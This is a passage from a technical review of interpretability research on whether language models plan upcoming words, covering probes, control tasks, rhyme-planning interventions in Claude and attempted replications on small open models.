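A transformer with fixed weights computes h from the text up to position i and from nothing else. Let x be that text and y a later token. For anyone who has x, h adds no information, so p(y | x, h) = p(y | x). It follows that

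I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I is mutual information. A probe can therefore reveal no more about the future than the preceding text already contains. If the model samples its words at random, neither the text nor the hidden state contains the outcome of the draw. If it always takes the most likely token, the text determines the whole continuation, and anyone with a copy of the model could predict every word by running it.

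Any information a probe uses to recover "rabbit" at the newline was already in the prompt. The probe's success may still show that the model has already worked out "rabbit" from the first line, because a linear probe can do only a little of that computation itself. It is hard to judge how much the probe did from its accuracy alone, which is why the baselines matter.

In a hypothetical set of 100 couplets, 50 have a first line ending in "light", and the model ends the second line with "night" 30 times and "bright" 20 times. The other 50 have a first line ending in "day", and the model ends the second line with "away" 25 times, "stay" 15 times and "grey" 10 times. A predictor that uses only overall word frequencies would always choose "night" and be right in 30% of cases. A predictor that uses only the cue would choose "night" after "light" and "away" after "day", and be right in 55%.

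A probe at the newline could score 55%, nearly double the frequency baseline, even if the hidden state contained only the cue word, "light" or "day". A score of 60% would not settle whether the state contains more, since the standard error on 100 couplets is about five percentage points. A score of 75% would show that it does, but the extra information could be the topic of the first line, from which the probe could predict that a couplet about sleep ends in "night". A fair test would then also need a baseline from a classifier of similar power that takes the whole first line as input.

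The inequality above implies that an ideal predictor given the text always does at least as well as the best probe. Comparing a probe with a text baseline is therefore informative only when the baseline is too simple to repeat the model's computation. If a simple classifier fails on the text but an equally simple one succeeds on the hidden state, the model has probably done some of the computation needed for the prediction.

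### Several tokens from one hidden state

Much of this research starts from *Future Lens*, in which Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how many upcoming tokens they could recover from the hidden state at a single position. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They tested 1,000 positions from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, with an average of 535 tokens before each. They kept only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to predict.

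Two of the four methods were linear. One was the probe described above, which maps a hidden state directly to scores over the vocabulary. The other predicted the final-layer hidden state at the later position and passed it through GPT-J's own output matrix. The probe is simple in form but can still memorise a great deal, because W alone has more than 200 million weights (4,096 hidden-state dimensions times 50,400 vocabulary entries), while the training set had 100,000 tokens.

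The remaining two methods used GPT-J as the decoder. In one, Pal and colleagues gave the model a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", which it continues with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" from one layer and inserted it at the last position of an unrelated phrase, such as "Tell me something about". If the model wrote "New York City", that one vector must have carried the information, because the new phrase did not mention the arena. In the other, they replaced the phrase with ten trainable vectors, which they optimised to extract as much information as possible about the later tokens.

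The learned prompts did best, matching GPT-J's own later predictions more than 48% of the time at the best layers. A baseline that used only counts of token pairs reached 20.1% for the token after next. Accuracy on later tokens peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the next token was highest in the last layer. This fits the architecture, because information in the middle layers can still reach later positions through attention.

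The two prompt methods, which produced the higher figures, use more than the hidden state. To predict a later token, they also receive the true tokens in between. When the target is "City", the model has the inserted state and the words "New York", and it might well write "City" after "New York" without the state. The linear methods don't receive these tokens. At the middle layer where the learned prompts peaked, the fixed phrases were less accurate than the linear probes on the token after next for seven of the eight token types that Pal and colleagues distinguish. Two tokens further on, the best fixed-phrase score was 36.5%, while the linear methods had fallen to about 15%, most likely because the fixed phrases had by then received three true tokens. The learned prompts still scored 46.9% there, so the state probably contributed something, but measuring how much would require inserting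 an unrelated state while keeping the true tokens.

Pal and colleagues also found that future tokens were easiest to decode where the text was already predictable. The learned prompts got the token after next right in 26% of cases when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and in 95% when it was above 90%. Names of several tokens do not seem to account for this, since accuracy on them was similar or slightly lower (44%, 42% and 37% for the second, third and fourth tokens).

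Although inserting the state into another text is an intervention, it tests what the state contains, not whether GPT-J relies on it in the original text. When GPT-J predicts the token after "New" in the original text, it can attend to "in", but it can also attend to "Madison Square Garden" and retrieve the city again. Pal and colleagues claimed that a single state encodes information about tokens beyond the next one, up to the limit of four that they tested, but they did not describe this as planning.

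### A short horizon in chain-of-thought reasoning

Longer horizons matter most where a model has to take many steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a probe called Tele-Lens to chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Tele-Lens is slightly more powerful than a linear probe. It computes

h′ = GeLU((h + e(δ))A)B, and then p = softmax(h′L).

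Here e(δ) is a learned vector for the distance δ to the target token, A compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and B expands the result to the state's original size. L is the model's own output matrix, which stays fixed. Without e(δ), the same adapter predicts the final answer, and with a different last step it predicts the length of the reasoning.

Xu and colleagues tested two models on 12 tasks, ranging from general-knowledge questions to algorithmic puzzles. They used Qwen3-32B without further training, and they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the tasks by reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 model's reasoning was much shorter and more decisive, so they treated that model as an upper bound on planning for these tasks.

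For the trained model, top-5 accuracy exceeded 50% only for the next two tokens and generally declined for later ones, most of all on questions about facts and meaning. The exceptions were tasks with a regular structure. In Parity, the model has to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and in Cycle, whether two nodes of a graph lie on the same loop. In both, tokens further ahead remained decodable. Xu and colleagues describe this as longer-term planning limited to structured tasks. It could equally resemble Hanna and Ameisen's 0, 2, 4, 6 example, since a chain of thought that repeats one pattern for every digit or edge is predictable many tokens ahead from the pattern alone. This long-range decodability was much weaker in Qwen3-32B, which had not been trained on these tasks.

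The final answer is a better test of foresight, because a fixed pattern doesn't determine it. In Parity, the model counts through the digits one at a time, and Xu and colleagues applied the probe after each count. The values below are the probabilities for the correct answer, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Point in the chain of thought | Model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits still to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
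| One digit still to count | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Just after the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Best value after the count | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The prompt contains the whole sequence of digits and so determines the correct answer, which means the information limit would allow a perfect probe from the first token onwards. Yet Tele-Lens still could not read the answer when the models had one digit left to count. Both models were also close to guessing when they had to answer without a chain of thought. The simplest explanation is that they had not yet computed the answer, although they could have stored it in a form that Tele-Lens could not read.

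On multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe detected signs of the final answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a gist rather than a plan for the reasoning that follows. On almost all tasks, the early probe was less accurate than the same model answering directly without a chain of thought, and much less accurate than the model with one. A model can compute a tentative answer from the question, as it would when answering directly, without representing any of the steps it is about to write.

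Their results on reasoning length show how a simple cue can be mistaken for foresight. Probes at the first tokens gave unreliable estimates on most tasks but did well on Parity and on Subsum, which asks for the largest sum of a subsequence of numbers. In both tasks, the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input the model has just processed, so the probe needs only the input length. Estimates were poor in Cycle, where the length depends on the path between the two nodes, which the model cannot read directly from the input.

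### Whole responses from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, arguing that a model plans parts of its entire response as soon as it has read the prompt. They test whether a probe on the prompt's hidden states can predict a property g(y) of the response y. If the prediction is clearly better than chance, they conclude that the model plans.

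They chose six properties:

- the number of tokens in the response;
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution;
- the animal that the model introduces into a story;
- the option it chooses in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasons;
- whether its answer to a difficult question is correct;
- whether it correctly accepts or rejects a factual statement.

The probes were small MLPs with one hidden layer, and the models included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters. For instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones. On the other properties, the probes did better than random guessing. Most of these results also held when Dong and colleagues trained a probe on one set of prompts and tested it on another, although accuracy fell. Within each model family, probes did better on larger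 models.

Random guessing is a weak baseline here. A question about the causes of a war usually gets a longer answer than a question about a date, so a classifier that reads only the question could predict length quite well. Similarly, the number of steps depends on the difficulty of the problem, and the chosen option depends on the question and the options. A classifier could use these relationships even if the model hasn't represented its response. Testing on a second set of prompts doesn't remove the problem, because long questions and hard problems have similar effects in both sets.

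To obtain more examples, Dong and colleagues also cut responses off at random points several tokens before the animal, the chosen option or the end, and saved the hidden state at each cut. They kept all examples from one response in the same part of the data, so the probe was not trained on fragments of its test responses. But these hidden states can contain information from the part of the response already written, which may make the property easier to predict.

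In a separate analysis, Dong and colleagues tracked the accuracy of probes for the story animal and for answer correctness through the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial overview, then a more local phase, then a final phase in which the accumulated text makes the outcome clearer. The dip is compatible with a stored target, since later positions can use attention to retrieve it from the prompt and need not all hold a copy. One would also expect the dip without a target if early states reflect the prompt, middle states mostly concern the next few words, and late states reflect a context that has narrowed the options.

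Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, and these estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions. The researchers take this as evidence that the hidden states contain more planning information than the models can report. The gap could also arise simply because the probe has learned from many examples how long this model's answers to different questions tend to be, while the model may never have had to learn that relation. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the representations affect the response at all, which they call the main question for further work.

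### The topic of the next paragraph

A paragraph is long enough for a model to benefit from some preparation, and the break before it is an obvious place to look for that preparation. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) decoded the hidden states at the blank line between two paragraphs written by Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. Like Dong and colleagues, they equate planning with decodability, though they acknowledge that a complex enough probe may infer a plan that isn't there and that a failed probe doesn't show there is no plan.

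Their first method resembles the transplant in *Future Lens*. They copied the blank-line token's states at all layers into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. For the second method, they trained a linear map from the states to an embedding, a vector that summarises a passage, and used an existing decoder to turn the embedding into text. They then measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the decoded text and of the paragraph the model actually wrote.

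| Source of the decoded paragraph | Mean similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| States copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map to an embedding | 0.55 |
| Model rerun on the whole preceding text | 0.82 |

Decoding from the hidden states therefore worked about as well as giving the model five tokens of the paragraph. The decoded paragraphs matched the subject more often than the details. With the linear map, 76% were at least in a related general domain, compared with 51% when the model was given ten real tokens. But only 3% shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 17% for five real tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the end of the prompt. They recovered the general subject fairly often, but little else.

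The rerun in the last row uses all of the text, so its higher score is no surprise. The empty prompt is too weak a baseline because it provides no information about the text. Successive paragraphs of one answer usually share a subject, so a state that recorded only the subject of the answer so far would easily score higher than an empty prompt.

Another of their experiments partly addresses this. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They then copied the hidden state from a single position into an empty prompt and measured how closely the resulting text matched the second topic. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The state at the break contained information about the new topic, so the model was not simply continuing the old one.

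The low value before the break suggests that this model did not prepare the second paragraph while finishing the first, and Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively myopic. The model also uses the state at the break to predict the first token of the new paragraph. Knowing the topic helps with that prediction, so the topic information there could be what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb. In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics, so attention could retrieve the second topic at the break without any earlier preparation.

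That experiment compared continuations about kidney disease and monster trucks. Pochinkov and colleagues combined the lower layers from one run with the upper layers from the other and checked which topic the model wrote about. In a model with 42 layers, the first 25 made little difference, and layers 25 to 35 made the most difference. The result shows that the copied state contains the topic, but it doesn't show what the original run would have written if only that state had been different.

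### Swapping the prompt's last state in the animal stories

Hanna and Ameisen ran this kind of test on Dong and colleagues' stories. They gave each model the first sentences of 1,000 short children's stories and had it add one sentence with a new animal character. They kept the stories where that animal was one of the four most common, usually 600 or more stories, and trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units on the state at the last token of the prompt.

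The probe worked for Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also tested, with a macro F1 between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Macro F1 came close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B but stayed below 0.5 for the other Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with a random one that had led to a different animal. At the last token of the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states at all layers with those from the second prompt, then let the model continue generating text. They did this for every model except Qwen3-32B, which their software did not support.

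If the last prompt token stored the animal and the model relied on that information, the second story's animal should have appeared. This happened in under 10% of cases for every model, and in over 70% the animal did not change. Some of the changes may have come from a new first word rather than a transferred animal, because replacing the final-layer state forces the model to begin with the first token of the other continuation, which can lead to a different sentence. Llama-3-8B responded to the replacement more often than the Qwen models, so the result is less clear for the model on which the probe worked best.

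The information the probe recovered was therefore mostly insufficient to change the animal. But the model may still have had a plan, because every other position in the prompt kept its original states. If the model had represented "fox" at the end of the story's first sentence, for example, later positions could still attend to it there after the swap. Hanna and Ameisen similarly concede that several features might determine the animal, in which case one would have to change all of them. Replacing the states at every position would not help, because the model would then have the second prompt's states throughout and would write the second story.

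A more informative experiment would replace the states at selected groups of positions. If replacing the states at the instruction after the story transferred the animal, with those of the story's first sentence left unchanged, that would be evidence that the model stores the animal outside the sentence that suggested it. If only replacements within that sentence had an effect, association and late lookup would remain likely explanations.

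Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the model plans here, and it applies wherever a plan might be. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage where a girl and her father are polishing a car. Many animals can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" do little to prepare for it, and even a successful transfer would have met only their forward condition.

### Control tasks and information that the model does not use

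The story probes were small neural networks, which can learn relations that the language model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from its hidden state in ELMo, an older, recurrent language model.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech as in the real task. The label stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have represented these labels, since they were invented for the control task. A probe can learn them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

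| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the probes are practically equal in accuracy. On the control task, the large MLP memorised nearly everything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Limiting the size of the MLP helped and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help consistently. Hewitt and Liang also found that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave a slightly more accurate linear probe than its second, but the second gave a more selective one, perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first.

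*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that the random labels in control tasks create an unnatural problem. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the hidden states. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to extract, and the paper reports that it avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

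For future tokens, a similar control could assign each cue a random target, so that "table" is the target for every first line ending in "light". If the probe learns these pairs as well as it learns the real rhymes, its success on the real rhymes may rest on recognising the cue. High selectivity would be more encouraging, but it would not rule out this explanation. If a hidden state contains the sound of "light", a probe can read the rhyme family from it more easily than a random label. The probe would therefore be selective even if the model had stored only the sound of the word it had just processed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That may be adequate for the part of speech of a present word, but a state that supports a selective probe for a future word may encode only something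 that predicts the word.

A stricter control keeps the cue constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a comparable control for position in the text. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other relation between states and labels. The real probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases. Their average advantage in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For couplets, the equivalent would be to shuffle the last words among couplets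 with the same cue. A probe that beats this control must be distinguishing between couplets that share a cue.

None of these controls tests whether the language model uses what the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues as evidence that probes can decode information a model doesn't use. In reviewing earlier work, Dong and colleagues also mention that hidden states encode more than models actively use. Ma and Rui's passive attention accumulation is one way such information could get into a hidden state. A control task can show that a property is in the state and that the probe did not simply memorise it, but both can be true even if the property has no effect on the output.

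### What a successful probe licenses

If a linear probe at the newline predicts the model's own rhyme words better than word frequency does, better than the cue does, and better than a control that shuffles the words within each cue, then the hidden state contains information about the coming word beyond the identity of the cue. That information is also in a form that a linear classifier can use. If a similar classifier does worse when given the text of the first line instead, the model has probably computed something that makes the word easier to predict. Ma and Rui's probes on couplets, which they compare with probes on general text, support such conclusions about a particular position.

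Decoding a later word from a hidden state does not establish that the model had selected that word, since the probe might have made the selection from a sound and a topic. Measures of mutual information also detect anything correlated with the later word. Testing whether the information influences the ending, or the words leading up to it, requires an intervention in the original text.

A probe's failure supports weaker conclusions than its success, because the information may be at another position, in a form too complex for the probe, or spread over several states that are uninformative individually. The Parity result is more persuasive than most negative results because the same kind of probe succeeded one digit later and the models could not give the answer directly either.

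A probe can be useful whether the signal it reads is a plan or an early guess. Xu and colleagues used their early answer probe to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its chain of thought. The model skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, while average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. In research on planning, probes are most useful for choosing where to intervene, since they can show at which position and layer a later word first becomes readable.

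## Planned rhymes in Claude models and attempts to repeat the result

A probe predicts a later word from a hidden state. Lindsey and colleagues worked in the opposite direction with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They started from "rabbit", the word the model had written at the end of the carrot couplet, and traced its causes back through the layers and positions to the newline before the second line. They then changed the model's activity at that newline and tested the effect.

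### Tracing "rabbit" back to the newline

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which show which features contributed to a particular output. To build them, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate Claude's MLP layers. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which does roughly the same computation using features that people can often name. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they added error nodes, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copied the attention weights from Claude's run on the prompt and held them fixed, so the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did.

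Each node in the graph is a feature active at some position, and each edge measures how much one feature directly contributes to another. The researchers start from the output "rabbit", follow the edges backwards, remove nodes that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

In the carrot couplet, features at "it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features at the newline for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then contribute to "say rabbit" features at the position just before "rabbit" in the second line, which raise the probability of "rabbit". The full graph also has features for earlier sounds in the candidates, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

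The "rabbit" features at the newline are ordinary representations of the word, unlike the "say rabbit" features at the end of the line. This difference matters for the attempts to repeat the result.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample of successes. The main evidence therefore comes from interventions on Claude itself.

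### What happened when the researchers changed the newline

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, Claude switched to "habit". Association with "carrot" does not easily explain this, because a model that had lost "rabbit" but still followed the topic would more likely have chosen another animal or a food. The result shows that the newline helped select the particular word, but the rhyming sound could still have come from a late lookup of "grab it".

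The researchers next injected words that the poem gave no reason to expect. They took a feature for "green" from a separate poem. This feature is active on "green" in many contexts, even when the word is misspelled. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and amplified "green" at each token in turn. The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

If the feature simply pushed the model to write "green", it should have worked best just before the last word, the position with the shortest route to the output. It had no effect there, so it probably acts indirectly, with later positions retrieving the word from the newline and turning it into a signal to write that word.

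To study the words in between, the researchers computed a second graph, for "like". The same "rabbit" features contributed to "like" by activating features that typically precede comparisons such as "like a", which would explain why suppressing "rabbit" also removed "like". When the researchers let the model rewrite the whole line, drawing 500 samples for each intervention, the sentence structure changed to lead up to the new ending.

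The broadest test used a random sample of 25 poems. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines end with the injected word even though it doesn't rhyme with "light".

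One of the published successes ends in a different word from the one injected. After a first line about clouds and rain, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare." If the 70% includes lines like this, the rate for the exact word is lower. The example also suggests that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

The 70% figure measures how often the researchers could impose an ending, not how often Claude plans. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, which they say may be because the transcoder lacks features for some words or because the model does not always plan.

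### What the position effect leaves open

The position sweep is strong evidence against a general bias towards "green", which would have raised the word's probability from other positions too. The effect at the newline is also evidence against pure improvisation in the carrot couplet.

The suppression result is better evidence of what Claude normally does than the injections, because suppression acts on features the model had activated itself. A strong injection might produce an ending through a mechanism the model rarely uses.

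Association is harder to rule out. An injected "rabbit" might make the whole line about rabbits, and the word might then come last because lines of verse often end in a prominent noun. Several of the published lines contain related words. "Green" appears with a meadow and "verdant", and in a couplet about books, the "rabbit" injection produced pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". These words could be preparation for the ending, or the injected concept could have made each of them more likely independently.

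The first interventions partly address this, because the researchers measured only the last word and did not resample the rest of the line. "Green" became likely even though the line was about a starving creature, so it cannot have depended on green-related words written earlier. But it might also have become likely elsewhere in the line. Measuring its probability wherever an adjective or noun could appear would show whether it served as a topic for the line or as its ending.

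A second control would inject a related word, such as "burrow", and count the lines that end in "rabbit". If many do, association alone can produce the ending. A third would inject "rabbit" at a line break in prose, where lines don't have to end in a particular word. The researchers could also inject, at matched strengths, features for words that fit the first line's topic equally well, only some of which rhyme with it. The rhyming words should determine the ending at lower strengths if the newline holds a target for the rhyme, whereas rhyme should make little difference if it holds a topic.

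### The same intervention on small open models

Jacopin applied the suppress-and-inject intervention to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models. He used publicly available cross-layer transcoders and tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. He calls this a stress test rather than a faithful reproduction, because he could not compute attribution graphs for these transcoders.

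He had to find the features another way, so he compared the direction each feature adds to the hidden state with the vectors for all tokens. He kept the features that most favoured a clean English word and grouped them by rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. This search tends to find features like Claude's "say rabbit", but it could miss features that represent a word without pushing the model to write it next.

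In the main test, the prompt is a four-line poem that lacks only its last word. One poem's third line ends in "about", and its fourth reads "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected "around", testing each position at eight strengths. In Gemma, the probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 48%, but only when the intervention was at the final token of the prompt. In Llama, an injected "that" reached 85%, also at the final token. The five Qwen3 combinations never reached 1%, though each also had a single effective position, either the final token or the one before it. Intervening at a newline had no effect in any of the seven combinations.

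He also reanalysed 444 earlier pairings of a prompt with an injected word. In all 247 with a detectable effect, the effect was greatest at the final token.

The open models therefore reproduce the single peak but not its location, and a peak at the final token is weak evidence about when a model chooses its rhyme. When Jacopin injected random features, they also raised the probability of the words they most promote by the largest amount at the final token in most trials, although that probability never exceeded 0.3%. The features he suppressed were inactive at that token, so unlike Lindsey and colleagues, he was not removing anything the model had represented.

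Jacopin then looked for a plan directly. On one prompt for each combination, he checked every active feature at the newlines and counted those whose direction favoured the coming rhyme. With Gemma, no features at the newlines favoured it, compared with 0.28% at positions in the middle of a line. With Llama, 1.02% did at the newlines and 2.06% in the middle of a line. Such features were not clearly more common at the newlines in any combination.

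### Letting the models write the whole line

A model has little to plan when the prompt lacks only its last word. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline before the fourth line, intervened there, and let the models write that line. He did this for four combinations, with 8,640 lines in total. The table compares lines written without intervention to lines written with both suppression and injection.

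| Model and transcoder | Lines per condition | Lines opening with the injected word | Lines ending in the injected rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 0 → 703 | 21 → 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 0 → 366 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 1 → 470 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 180 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

In Gemma and Llama, the injected word usually became the first word of the line and rarely affected the last word. A typical line is "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but still rhymes with "about".

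The rise from 21 to 38 is misleading, because a line that opens with "around" may also end by repeating it. When Jacopin counted only lines that did not contain "around", the number ending in its rhyme fell from 17 to zero. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but his original measure also found no clear effect. The experiment's detection threshold ranged from 1.3% to 6.1% of endings, depending on the combination, far below the 70% change that Lindsey and colleagues reported.

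Claude ended its lines with the injected word, while these models began theirs with it. This difference may come from the models or from the features, since injecting a feature that means "write 'around' next" just before a new line should make a model begin that line with "around". Steering with such features cannot show whether the newline holds another kind of plan.

Jacopin's activation patching avoids the problem because it needs no features. He used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where they had different rhymes. At every layer, he replaced the newline's hidden states in one poem with those from the other, then let Gemma write the fourth line. The line ended with the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, but the difference is not statistically significant. Replacing the states one layer at a time gave a similar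 result.

Without patching, Gemma ended 357 lines, or 28%, on the poem's own rhyme. If the newline alone had determined the rhyme, roughly that many patched lines should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. The newline's hidden states differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but Gemma did not use it for the rhyme.

This is good evidence against a stored rhyme at Gemma's newline. It doesn't distinguish improvisation from late lookup, since neither would produce an effect there. Jacopin considers improvisation the simplest explanation but acknowledges that he infers it from the absence of an effect.

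### How far the open-model results contradict the original

Jacopin's results contradict the general claim that language models store their rhymes at the newline. But they are weak evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he presents them as a boundary condition rather than a refutation. He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than the models he tested, and planning may appear only in larger models, as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. The small models also rhyme unreliably. Gemma rhymed only when given lines of verse to imitate, and Llama rhymed too rarely on the paired poems for Jacopin to include it in the patching test.

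He also found that apparently minor choices can determine whether steering works. In one Qwen3 combination, switching features changed the increase in the injected word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations. Lindsey and colleagues did not publish their steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so outside researchers cannot tell how strongly they had to steer Claude to get its 70%.

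Activation patching on a larger model that rhymes reliably would be a better test than another search for matching features, because it doesn't require a transcoder or a choice of intervention strength.

### The prolepsis study

Jacopin's sweeps grew out of an earlier project that readers could easily take for a successful replication. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) proposed that transformers commit to an answer in early layers, that attention heads carry the commitment forward, and that no later layer corrects it. He called this pattern prolepsis. In the paper's first version, from April, he reported that the planning site found in Claude also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

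A revised version from July withdrew the most important part of that claim. According to an added note, the effective position was the final token of the prompt, and the newline had no causal effect. Jacopin had also read some feature activity from the wrong point in the layer, which made rhyme features appear active when they were not. The two papers therefore agree, but they aren't independent results because they share an author, code and some data.

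The study and Anthropic both report a figure of 70%, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the share of lines that ended in the injected word. The study's is the share of pairings on Gemma (95 of 136) in which the injected word's probability was highest at the final token. This measures only where the probability peaked, so it includes many effects too weak to change the text. The word reached a probability of at least 10% in only nine pairings.

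Jacopin also tried six methods of redirecting the rhyme that did not use his rhyme-matched transcoder features, including a form of activation patching. All six failed, and he at first concluded that planning was visible only through transcoders. But the comparison was uneven, because he counted the six methods as successful only if the target became the model's most likely next word, while he judged transcoder steering by how much the target's probability rose. The transcoder test also suppressed the competing rhyme, which his appendix gives as one reason the other methods failed. The revised paper limits the conclusion to the six methods he tried.

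His evidence on attention heads is limited in a different way, because nothing so far connects the change in attention to the word that Gemma wrote. During the intervention, the most affected head's attention weight on the rhyme word fell from 0.316 to 0.270, but in the position sweep, steering at any position before the last left the injected word's probability at its baseline. The attention measurement also comes from a single prompt for each transcoder.

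The claim that no later layer corrects an early commitment relies partly on tests with factual questions. In Llama, replacing the hidden states of a question's subject changed the answer in 22.5% of cases when done in the first four layers, and never when done in the last four. Jacopin takes this to mean that the answer is fixed by layer 12. But later token positions may have already copied the relevant information from the subject by then. Changing the subject's hidden states would then have no effect, even if the answer was not yet fixed at the final position.

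### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers have since developed a way to look for words inside a model without training a transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a hidden state would change the probability of each word appearing now or later in the text. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

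The method starts with a small change to the hidden state h(ℓ, i) at layer ℓ and position i. This changes the final-layer state h(L, j) at position i and at later positions j. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes the effect, and the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, j) / ∂h(ℓ, i), for all j ≥ i.

To read a hidden state h, they compute

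softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix that converts final-layer states into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that a state like this one tends to make the model write. Each word also has its own direction at each layer, which the researchers can use to intervene.

The lens measures an average causal effect on the model's output, whereas a probe can use any correlation. Because the lens averages over unrelated texts, a high score for "rabbit" means that such a state generally makes "rabbit" more likely, but does not show that the model will write it in this text. The lens also covers only words that are single tokens, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

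The researchers tried it on a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and Claude completed the line as "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then exchanged "fight" for "light" in the hidden states. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for these words, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then c = V⁺h gives the amount of each word in the state h. Swapping the two numbers in c gives c′, and the new state is

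h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

The swap leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. After it, Claude's next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". The swap changed both the rhyme word and the word before it, as backward planning requires. It is also more specific than the "green" injection, because it replaces an already active word with another that fits the rhyme.

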